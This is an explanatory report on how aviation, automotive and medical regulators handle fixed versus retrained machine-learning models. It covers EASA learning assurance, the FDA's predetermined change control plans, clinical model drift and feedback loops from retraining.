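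Engineers can avoid this mistake by using a weaker argument. If earlier tests support a failure limit with 95% confidence, and engineers are 90% sure that the new version is no worse, they can claim the same limit with at least 85% confidence. The two doubts add up to at most 15%, whether or not they are independent. But the 90% needs separate evidence, such as replay results, and confidence falls again with each update justified this way.

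### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA's March 2024 concept paper sets out what the agency expects to ask of manufacturers who want approval for machine learning in aviation. Its central idea is learning assurance, a planned set of activities to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works well enough on data not used to train it.

Conventional aircraft development follows a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. EASA adds another V for data and training, so the process resembles a W. As Cima and colleagues describe it, the work goes roughly as follows:

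1. Engineers set requirements for the learned component.
2. They collect and label data, and separate the training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose candidate models and measures of success, then train and compare the candidates.
4. They evaluate the selected model on the test set and study its failures.
5. They convert it for the aircraft's computer and check its accuracy, speed and memory use there.
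6. They verify independently that the team used suitable data correctly, then test the component against the requirements of the whole system.

A retrained model can reuse the requirements and perhaps much of the data, but its results from training onwards are new. The concept paper also recommends strict version control, so that only tested and approved models go into operation. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) explained that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

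Covering the whole operational domain is especially difficult. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps in the domain, and suggests dividing it into small boxes and checking the data in each. Ten parameters, such as altitude, visibility and the angle of the sun, with five ranges each, give nearly 10 million boxes. Showing a failure rate below 1% in every box would take about 300 failure-free tests per box, or almost 3 billion in total. Some combinations never occur and some boxes can share evidence, but a new version would still need a very large number of tests.

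The concept paper also limits how critical the learned parts can be. For supervised learning, EASA will at first accept no aircraft components at assurance levels A or B, the two most demanding, because some methods of showing compliance at the highest levels do not yet exist. Under this guidance, even a fixed neural network cannot yet perform the most safety-critical functions.

### Learning in flight under EASA and FAA guidance

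The 2024 concept paper covers models that are "frozen" when EASA approves them. It excludes online learning, its term for learning in service. The exclusion does not prohibit learning in flight, but it leaves makers without guidance on it.

EASA's formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, is stricter. EASA published it on 10 November 2025 and describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that "at this stage" the proposal does not permit online learning, in which a model learns during operation, in certified environments. Developers must train offline and introduce new versions through controlled, documented changes. EASA presents this as an initial safety boundary.

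AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to each part of aviation. EASA's list of recent work for the September 2026 conference includes a draft third issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June, but no second proposal. EASA (2026) invited comments on the draft until 12 August and said the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation.

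Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, can take place entirely in a simulator and end with a fixed model, so adding it to the guidance doesn't by itself allow an aircraft to learn in flight. mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that the draft also provides for "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions to gather data. If a new version can run in the background without controlling anything, its makers can collect evidence about that exact version before anyone depends on it.

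The FAA's 2024 roadmap neither approves nor permanently bans AI that keeps learning in service. It separates this "learning AI" from "learned AI", whose models are fixed, and the FAA wants to establish different assurance methods for the two. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the FAA's view that makers can assure a learned system during design and validation. Learning systems may adapt in ways that end up "weakening their original safety profile", according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, which gives the FAA a reason to treat them separately.

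Detailed industry standards are still in development. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026 as the target date for ED-324, an aviation standard for AI from the European standards body EUROCAE.

### The car standards

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts and extends the car industry's ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (the standard on functional insufficiencies) for AI. The industry also has UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, which covers the assurance case for a fully autonomous product, including one with no human driver to take over.

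| Standard | What it asks of a trained component | What it asks after a change |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Safety requirements, reviews and tests suited to the component's risk grade, as for other software | An impact analysis, then repetition of the affected safety work |
| ISO 21448 | A search for situations the function handles wrongly, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | Renewed analysis if the change or experience on the road reveals new risks |
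| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI and its data, and an argument that it meets them | Monitoring in use, and a return to the affected stages of development |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that covers training data, learned behaviour and the whole vehicle | An updated safety case, including an argument that changes in learned behaviour do not compromise safety |

ISO 26262 is hard to apply to neural networks because its software methods assume that engineers can review a design and trace it to requirements. A reviewer can inspect the program that runs a network, but would learn almost nothing about how the network handles closed ramps by reading its 31 million weights. ISO/PAS 8800 helps by focusing instead on the data, the training and measured performance.

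ISO 26262 lets makers count experience on the road through a proven-in-use argument. For the strictest grade, ASIL D, the maker needs about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident. This figure comes from the same calculation as the 3/n rule, but at 70% confidence, where 1.2 replaces 3. A million cars driving an hour a day would take more than three years to collect those hours. A maker that changed the component during that time would have to show that the earlier experience still applied, which is hard to do for new weights that affect the output for nearly every input.

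UL 4600 does not require a set number of test miles. The maker chooses its evidence and has to defend the choice to an independent assessor. This can make it easier to give partial credit for old results than under a fixed mileage target, because the maker can explain which results remain valid and why. It also depends heavily on the assessor's ability to spot a bad explanation.

All four standards allow retraining if the carmaker repeats the work it affects. The standards are mostly voluntary, so whether the carmaker also needs permission from an authority depends on the law where it sells or operates the cars.

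### Can a good process produce an unsafe model?

A team can follow every step of the W and still produce a model that misses the cones across a closed ramp. The paperwork shows how carefully the team worked, but not whether the model will recognise the cones. This objection is stronger for machine learning than for conventional software, because the connection between a careful process and safe behaviour is less well understood.

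The MLEAP consortium tested several ways of judging whether a dataset is complete and representative, and concluded that they all "remain fuzzy" and need rigorous analysis by experts. It also warned that some measures meant to predict how well a model will handle new data are negatively correlated with how well it actually does. A maker could calculate such a measure correctly and end up with more confidence in the worse of two models.

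Defenders of process evidence can reply that testing alone cannot show that a system meets the required failure rates. Three billion flight hours would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for about 340 years. Process checks also prevent mistakes that no amount of testing would reveal. If the team accidentally put its test images in the training set, a larger test set with the same flaw would make a misleading result look more convincing. Similarly, more tests of a 32-bit model would not reveal errors in an 8-bit version that was installed without being checked.

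This reply shows that a sound process is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. The good record of DO-178C software is only weak evidence that it is, since that record comes mostly from code that engineers could trace line by line to its requirements. EASA's limits on critical uses suggest that it sees this gap too.

A better defence is to treat approval as a judgement that later evidence can overturn. EASA told Halldale that NPA 2025-07 would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, look for deviations in service and keep traceable records. Those records can show that an approved version performs worse than claimed in its assurance case, if they include which version was running at the time.

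## What happens when a fixed model goes out of date

The main objection to fixing a model is that service records may later show that drift has made it less accurate. Retraining on newer records is not a simple fix, because models lose accuracy at very different rates, and in medicine the newer records often reflect the old model's influence.

### Three kinds of drift

New equipment can cause a covariate shift, or change in the inputs. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography software on images from 115,973 British women. The software recommended recalling 6.3% of women for further checks when the images came from an older Hologic X-ray machine, and 10.9% when they came from a newer Hologic machine. A hospital's images can also change without a new machine, because image-processing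 software varies over time, as *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found across the UK.

Flu brings a prior shift every winter, when the disease becomes more common, as Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) note in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*. Suppose that 80% of people with flu have a cough, compared with 20% of people without it. In winter, when 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, the probability that a coughing patient has it is

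(0.8 × 0.10) / (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 31%

In summer, when only 1% of patients have flu, the same calculation gives 4%. A fixed model trained in winter would still give 31%. It would be badly calibrated, predicting about 310 cases of flu for every 1,000 coughing patients when about 40 would occur. Its AUROC would not change, because it would still rank coughing patients above the others.

A new hospital policy can cause a concept shift by changing how an input relates to the outcome. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a sepsis model that learns to treat a doctor's order for a lactate test as a sign of sepsis. If the hospital then starts to require the test for many more patients, an order is much weaker evidence that the doctor suspects sepsis, and the model becomes less accurate.

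Engineers can repair the flu model by lowering all its probabilities, but the sepsis model gives the wrong weight to one of its inputs. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* calls the flu model's problem level drift and the sepsis model's problem structural drift. Only structural drift requires new weights, so it matters which of the two is more common.

### How far models decline

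In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models for 18 to 24 months in routine use at a large health-care organisation. Nobody changed the models' weights, inputs or alarm thresholds during that time.

| What the model predicts | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after month 6 | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope after month 6 | Usual wait for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
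| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Poor outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 7–30 days |

A calibration slope below the ideal of 1 means that a model's predictions are too extreme. The ward model had a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36, where the ideal intercept is 0. If both numbers describe one fitted line, patients with a predicted risk of 80% had a true risk of about 65%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% had a true risk of about 8%.

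In the first six months, the ward and sepsis models each lost only 0.01 of AUROC, but their calibration slopes fell to 0.88 and 0.86. A hospital that checked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The decline in calibration was much more strongly associated with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in the patients' demographics. This association does not prove that missing data caused the decline, and four models at one organisation are too few to establish a typical rate of ageing.

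In models that forecast hospital admissions from emergency departments, calibration also worsened more than ranking. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* applied a model built on data from 2016 and 2017 to the following six years. Its mean AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 in its training data, but its average error in the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. (The 0.04 was measured on the training data, so it makes the model's initial accuracy look better than it was.) *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a larger decline in a model for children. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while its bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6.

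Other models have held up well. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found no significant change in AUROC over the years for models of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but not enough to make the models less useful for clinical decisions. Outcomes for those two models came from discharge codes, while outcomes for the kidney model came from laboratory values. Changes in how hospitals coded the diseases may therefore explain some or all of the shift.

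In the Silesian intensive-care registry, which covers 2010 to 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death differed between the earlier and later years, but the changes partly cancelled each other out. A model built on the earlier patients still ranked the later ones well and had a calibration slope near 1. Only the overall level of risk had changed. Updating the model's baseline risk can correct this kind of change, called level drift.

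Researchers have also known for years that a model can keep ranking cases well while its calibration worsens. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and compared how their performance changed over time. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* gives a more recent example, a 2016 model of severe tooth loss. Its AUC (the same measure as AUROC) fell only from 0.864 to 0.850 by 2024, but by then only 79 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted.

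Makers can also train a model so that its performance declines more slowly. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared methods on records from two US health systems. When tested at the second system, a model trained on a single year's data lost 11.5% of its performance within two years, while the paper's own method, ADAPT, lost 2.64%. A third method, Maximin, lost only 1.77% over eight years but had the lowest worst-case AUC in the comparison, 0.731, so a model that declines slowly may still perform poorly.

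### Retraining on records the model has changed

A prediction helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, and the action changes the records that the next version learns from. Suppose 100 patients have a dangerous pattern of test results, and 40 of them would die without extra care. The model correctly raises an alarm for all 100, and doctors save 20 of the 40. The records now show 20 deaths among 100 patients with this pattern, so a model retrained on them will estimate the risk at 20%, even though the risk without extra care is still 40%. If the alarm sounds only above 30%, the new version will not raise it, patients will stop getting the extra care, and deaths will return to 40 in 100.

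Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call this label inversion. They simulated it with intensive-care records divided into ten periods. They trained a model on one period to predict death, then applied it to the next. They changed the recorded outcome to survival for a set share of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted. They then retrained the model on the altered records, set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and repeated the process.

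Even when doctors prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. For every 1,000 patients who would survive, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. Performance fell mostly in the first one or two rounds and was fairly stable afterwards. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 when the model had no influence, 0.48 when doctors prevented 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, and 0.41 when they prevented 50%.

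These losses seem large for so few prevented deaths. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly judged safe received too little attention and died. A model that has to catch 90% of deaths must lower its threshold to include these patients, so this assumption may account for much of the damage at the 5% setting.

Feedback can also make a wrong prediction come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model used to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model gives a patient with failing lungs and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital requires 10%, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model gives similar patients no chance of survival,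 even if ECMO has improved enough to save some of them.

Adam and colleagues simulated this kind of loop with 31,269 intensive-care stays. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, they recorded a death. When clinicians trusted every prediction, the false-positive rate started at 20% and rose with each update, while the AUC barely moved. Updating on only the newest data did the most harm, and refitting on all the data did less. This is a problem for models that learn in service, because the quickest way to adapt to a change was also the most vulnerable to the model's own mistakes.

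In the same study, regularly updating a 1997 model worked much better than leaving it alone when the records were clean, but worse when the feedback loop was present. Adam and colleagues seem to have scored the updated model against the corrupted records, which makes the second comparison less decisive. Complete trust by clinicians is also an extreme assumption, and the damage was much smaller when the simulated clinicians were sceptical.

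The emergency-department studies support retraining. In 2024, the children's model had an AUROC of 0.838 and a bed error of 1.78 with weekly retraining, compared with 0.799 and 10.6 for the fixed version. Monthly retraining did almost as well as weekly over the whole period. But these were simulations on past records, so the predictions could not have affected anyone's care. They show what retraining can achieve without such feedback, a condition that a forecast of how many beds to prepare may nearly meet but an alarm that sends a doctor to the bedside does not.

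Even a model that is never retrained can make later models less accurate. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), the published version of the study by Vaid and colleagues, also simulated building a new model to predict death after a kidney-injury model had been in use. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because preventing kidney injuries had also prevented some deaths. Scotland faced a similar problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that when the team was preparing version 4, family doctors could already see version 3 and might act on it.

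### When success looks like decline

If doctors prevent the outcomes that a model predicts, its predictions will look wrong afterwards. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When its alarms raised the proportion of treated patients by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40%, and the measured share of its alarms that were correct by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

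This may explain part of the decline that Kopanitsa measured. The two models whose calibration fell furthest, the ward and sepsis models, prompted staff to act quickly. If staff prevented some of the predicted emergencies, the predicted risks would have looked too high even without drift.

Stable accuracy can be just as misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate while its use harms patients. The imaginary ECMO model would pass an accuracy check because the patients it excludes do die.

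Hospitals could separate drift from feedback more easily if they recorded which predictions had influenced care, as Vaid recommends in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* Two simple remedies that would use such records are leaving the affected patients out of the training data and marking them with an extra input. Vaid and colleagues tried each separately, and neither fully restored the lost specificity.

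Ansari and colleagues instead estimate what would have happened without the treatment. This method recovered the true accuracy in their simulations, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and no test can confirm that the analysts have accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. Withholding predictions from randomly chosen patients would provide cleaner evidence, but it could put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the model.

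### Updates that break users' expectations

A retrained model can be more accurate and still cause its users to make more mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who has learned over a year that a 95% accurate model is reliable for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate version that makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and continues to trust the model for those patients.

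Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to sort objects with the help of a program that was right 80% of the time. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the program's accuracy to 85% for some workers. These workers did worse than those with no update if the new version made errors on objects that the old version had classified correctly, but better if it introduced no new errors.

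The workers eventually learned the new pattern of errors, but they found out after every round whether they had been right. A doctor may wait weeks to find out. The experiment also used artificial objects so that nobody could rely on expertise, and an experienced doctor might well catch some of the new errors. The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how large it would be in a hospital.

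Real updates introduce new errors. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the commercial program Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 642 with the older version. Its AUC for all cancers was 0.928, up from 0.908.

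Of the 200 interval cancers (those found between screenings), the old version gave 90 the highest score and the new version gave 89. But 23 cancers gained the highest score and 24 lost it. Radiologists who had learned which suspicious areas the old version tended to flag would have had to learn again, and they could not have known this from the totals.

Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, measure this kind of disruption with pairs of patients, one who has the outcome and one who does not. Their compatibility score is the proportion of the pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new one also ranks correctly. If the new AUROC is at least as high as the old one, the score can be no lower than

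(old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC

For the two versions of Transpara, this gives 0.92, so the update could have reversed up to 8% of the pairs that the old version ranked correctly. Developers can reduce such reversals by penalising them during training. In a test on intensive-care data, the penalty slightly raised compatibility, by 0.019, without a significant loss of AUROC.

Developers should eventually replace a fixed model with a much better one, even if the new model makes some errors the old one didn't. Those errors are a reason to tell users which cases the update handles differently, and perhaps to update less often than the data would allow.

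### Repairs that leave the weights alone

A hospital can often correct too many or too few alarms by moving the threshold. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues installed the mammography software at two London screening services without letting it affect care, using thresholds they had chosen with 2016 data. In the first weeks, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team adjusted the thresholds, the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Its AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so its ranking had not become worse.

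A higher threshold also misses more cancers and, like recalibration, cannot correct a bad ranking. One threshold may be wrong for some of the machines in the same screening programme. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, therefore tested separate thresholds for three types of machine in Switzerland. The terms of the regulator's approval determine whether a hospital may change a threshold on its own.

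The screening service can also narrow the software's range of use. If the software recalls too many women on one type of machine, the service can give images from that type of machine to two human readers and keep using the software on the rest. Kelly and colleagues already needed a second human reader for images that the software could not process. Narrowing the range of use works only while the service has enough readers.

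Hospitals have withdrawn models as a last resort. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, studied a sepsis model from the software company Epic at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. Jercich, in *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*, reported that total alerts per day rose by 43% from the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to the three weeks after it. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model linked to alert fatigue*. The pause came three to four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 patient arrived.

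### How long a decline can go unnoticed

To confirm that a model has become less accurate, a hospital has to wait until it has collected enough true outcomes. Suppose mammography software that used to catch 90% of the cancers found at screening now catches 80%. A statistical test with an 80% chance of detecting that fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 70 cancers. In the London trial, 73 of 9,266 women had a cancer found at screening. At that rate, a service that screens 500 women a week would need about 18 weeks to collect 70 cancers. If the software's detection rate fell only to 87%, the service would need about 670 cancers, which would take more than three years.

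Signals that do not depend on outcomes arrive much sooner. Kelly and colleagues noticed the excess recalls after about two weeks, although the rates varied so much from week to week that a smaller shift would have been hard to see. Kopanitsa found that missing and late inputs gave early warning of the decline in calibration. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* likewise advises hospitals to investigate a sudden rise in alerts. But these signals show only that something has changed. More sepsis alerts during a pandemic may mean the model is failing, or that more patients are very ill.

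Interval cancers take the longest to count, because many of the women seem healthy for months or years after the software has cleared them. Kelly and colleagues based their main results on 39 months of follow-up. A maker that released a new version every year would have replaced the software three times before the results for the first version were complete.

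## How regulators authorise changes to medical AI

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. If the maker later needs to change it, the agency generally requires another submission, so a company that releases a new version of its medical software every year may need permission each time.

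The type of submission depends mainly on risk. Makers of the riskiest devices apply for premarket approval (PMA) and must show directly that the device is safe and effective. Most other makers use the 510(k) process, in which they show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (the predicate). A third route, De Novo, is for low-risk or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

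The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that greatly alters the intended use. If the device instead has premarket approval, any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs further approval. Retraining a model to find more tumours could easily meet either threshold. For smaller changes, the maker only has to keep its own records and, if the device has premarket approval, mention the changes in a periodic report.

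### From discussion paper to statute

In April 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in a discussion paper. The maker would describe its planned changes, and how it would test them, in the original submission, and the FDA would review the plan together with the device. The first plans appeared in 2020, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One was for Caption Guidance, a program that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

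Congress gave predetermined change control plans a firm legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a maker needs no premarket approval supplement or new 510(k) for a change consistent with an authorised plan. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. Section 515C also covers medical devices without AI.

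The FDA's detailed advice for AI is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which it finalised in December 2024 (FDA, 2024) and reissued in August 2025 (FDA, 2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the 2025 edition and describes the same three-part plan and six examples as the 2024 edition. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose another approach if it satisfies the law.

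### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the maker plans. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify. These changes can improve measured performance, extend the range of inputs (for example, to images from another make of scanner) or adapt the device to a particular group within the patients it already serves. A statement such as "We will improve the model as new data become available" would be too vague.

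The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data.** The maker explains how it will collect and label new cases, and how it will keep the test cases away from the people who develop the model.
- **Retraining.** It states which parts of the model may change and what will trigger the work, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift.
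- **Performance.** It sets the tests, the statistical methods and the results that a new version must achieve.
- **Release.** It describes how the update will reach users, what they will learn about it, and how the company will monitor the new version.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then of all the changes together, because changes that are safe individually can cause harm when combined. Suppose one update makes a model that reads scans more sensitive to signs of disease, and another extends it to a machine that produces grainier images. With both updates, the model may mistake the grain for disease, even if each update worked well without the other.

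The FDA's examples, all of them invented, show where a plan stops.

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | More phones and tablets with good enough cameras | Images from a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
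| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition, at particular sites | The same retraining, but with a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Retraining to detect abnormalities more accurately | A claim of better performance in a subgroup of children |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |
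| Imaging system supplied with a drug | Faster detection of possible cancers | Use in a new group of patients, or with a different dose of the drug |

The FDA interprets plans strictly, as the ventilator example shows. The maker carried out a change that its plan listed, but could not use the promised reference standard, which is the method that determines the right answer for each test case. The FDA would therefore require a new submission, even if the substitute was just as good.

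If a maker sells a device that it has significantly changed outside the plan, the FDA generally regards the device as adulterated and misbranded, and can ask a court to order its seizure or stop its sale. A maker does not break any rule by deciding not to use its plan.

### Automatic and local changes

The FDA asks device makers to state whether each change will be automatic or manual. Automatic changes, which the agency also calls "continuous learning", are made to the model by software without a human decision. A change is manual if a person has to provide input, review the result or decide whether to go ahead. The FDA's guidance covers automatic changes, so US rules do not ban medical devices from learning while in use.

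The FDA uses "automatic" to describe both changes to a model and their installation, which can be confusing. If engineers retrain and approve a model and a pump then installs it overnight without anyone's confirmation, only the installation is automatic, because people controlled the change to the model. The change itself is automatic when a pump adjusts its own model's weights each night and starts using them in the morning.

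The FDA promises only to consider plans for automatic changes. It notes that such changes add complexity, suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may alter, and encourages them to discuss their plans with the agency before applying. None of its six examples involves a model that retrains itself.

Makers must also distinguish global changes, which are the same on every device, from local ones, which differ between hospitals or patients. The changes to the ventilator software are local because the maker installs the retrained model only at the sites concerned. The plan must explain which local conditions justify a separate version.

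Local versions of a medical AI system can suit each hospital's patients better, but they require more testing. Supporting a failure rate below 1% takes 300 cases without a failure for each version. If 50 hospitals each had their own version and shared no evidence, they would need 15,000 cases in total. A small hospital might take years to collect its 300, and its patients or equipment may have changed by then.

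### One update from plan to release

The intensive-care alarm shows how a plan works. The software reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects the onset of instability. The maker wants fewer false alarms without missing many more real emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original version catches 90% of onsets and the plan allows that rate to fall by up to 2 percentage points.

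1. The maker submits the plan with the original device, and the FDA authorises both.
2. Once it has collected enough new data, the maker retrains the model as the protocol describes.
3. It tests the new version on cases that the developers have not seen, and compares it with both the original version and the most recent one.
4. If the false-alarm rate is significantly lower and sensitivity is within the margin, the maker updates the labelling and tells users what has changed.
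5. It records the change in its quality system, the company's formal procedures for design and manufacturing, and releases the new version without another submission.

In step 3, the maker must show that the new version's true sensitivity is unlikely to be below 88%, two percentage points under the original's 90%. If the new version catches 810 of 900 onsets, its measured sensitivity is 90% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.0% to 92.0%, so it just passes. If it catches 360 of 400, its measured sensitivity is also 90%, but the interval starts at about 87.1%, so it fails. (Both calculations treat the original's 90% as exact.) An update can therefore fail because the test was too small, even when nothing suggests that the model is worse.

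Comparing each update with the original version matters because small losses add up. If each update could lose 2 percentage points of sensitivity relative to the previous version, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 80%. In the FDA's example, the margin is always measured from the original device, so the fifth update has to meet the same limit as the first.

When an updated version fails its test, the maker must investigate. The FDA allows a retest if the cause is unrelated to the plan, as a damaged file might be. Otherwise the maker must record the failure and not release the update. The hospital keeps its current version, and the maker can retrain again under the plan or apply to the FDA with different criteria.

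Suppose the retrained model can predict instability. This could be more valuable than fewer false alarms, but the maker can't add a claim of prediction under its plan, because the plan contains no method for testing one. The maker would have to make a new submission.

The example also has a weakness that the FDA does not discuss. If nurses respond to an alarm and prevent a patient's collapse, the maker may count the alarm as false. Vaid and colleagues simulated this feedback problem, and a strict acceptance test does not solve it if the test labels contain the same mistake.

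The FDA asks makers whether errors in the reference standard are independent of the model's errors or tend to occur with them, which gives reviewers a way to raise the problem. For the alarm, the maker could have specialists judge the signals from before each alarm, without knowing whether the software had sounded it or what staff did next. This would cost more than using the hospital's records but make the false-alarm rate much more trustworthy.

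### Approval of a method

Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), safety evidence still belongs to one version of a model, because the maker has to produce evidence for every new version and keep it on file. The FDA authorises the plan before those versions exist and does not review their test results before release.

Critics could reasonably object that the maker then judges its own updates. If it later applies for a change outside the plan, it has to summarise its earlier updates, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. A company with a late product and a result just below the limit has an obvious reason to interpret that result favourably.

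Setting the acceptance criteria in advance helps guard against this temptation, because the company cannot lower the limit after seeing the result. The company's quality system must also meet federal rules. The FDA must refuse premarket approval if the manufacturing controls don't meet those rules, and can withhold a 510(k) clearance if the failings are likely to pose a serious risk to health.

These safeguards work less well if the test was poor from the start. If the plan relies on test cases from two large city hospitals, every version can pass and still perform badly in rural clinics. Reviewers have to notice this when they authorise the plan, so that review matters more than the review of an ordinary update. The FDA therefore also asks how the maker will monitor performance in use, including in subgroups of patients, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version.

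The rule on predicates limits how far an unreviewed update can influence other products. A company that compares its new device with a competitor's must use the version the FDA authorised, without any changes made later under the competitor's plan. The updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

To inform users, the FDA also recommends that labelling mention the plan and describe the current version's performance and the data behind each change. A summary of overall accuracy may not be enough, because it can hide new errors, as the totals for the two versions of Transpara did.

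### How many makers use the plans

Few makers have obtained an authorised plan so far. The software vendor IntuitionLabs reports that 10.2% of new AI clearances in 2025 included one. The share among all AI devices is probably lower, since many reached the market before such plans existed. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to a Congressional Research Service brief that IntuitionLabs quotes.

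Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found, in a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, that most makers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). They call this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices (reported in Eglovitch 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

Makers of the other devices can still release minor updates without permission and apply separately for major ones, so the low figure does not show that those devices never change. Writing a plan takes work, and the maker has to predict what it will want to change before seeing how the device performs in use. If it guesses wrong, changing the plan generally requires a new submission. If the FDA finds problems with a plan that the maker cannot resolve, it may authorise the device only if the maker withdraws the plan. A small company that mainly wants to start selling may prefer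 not to include a plan.

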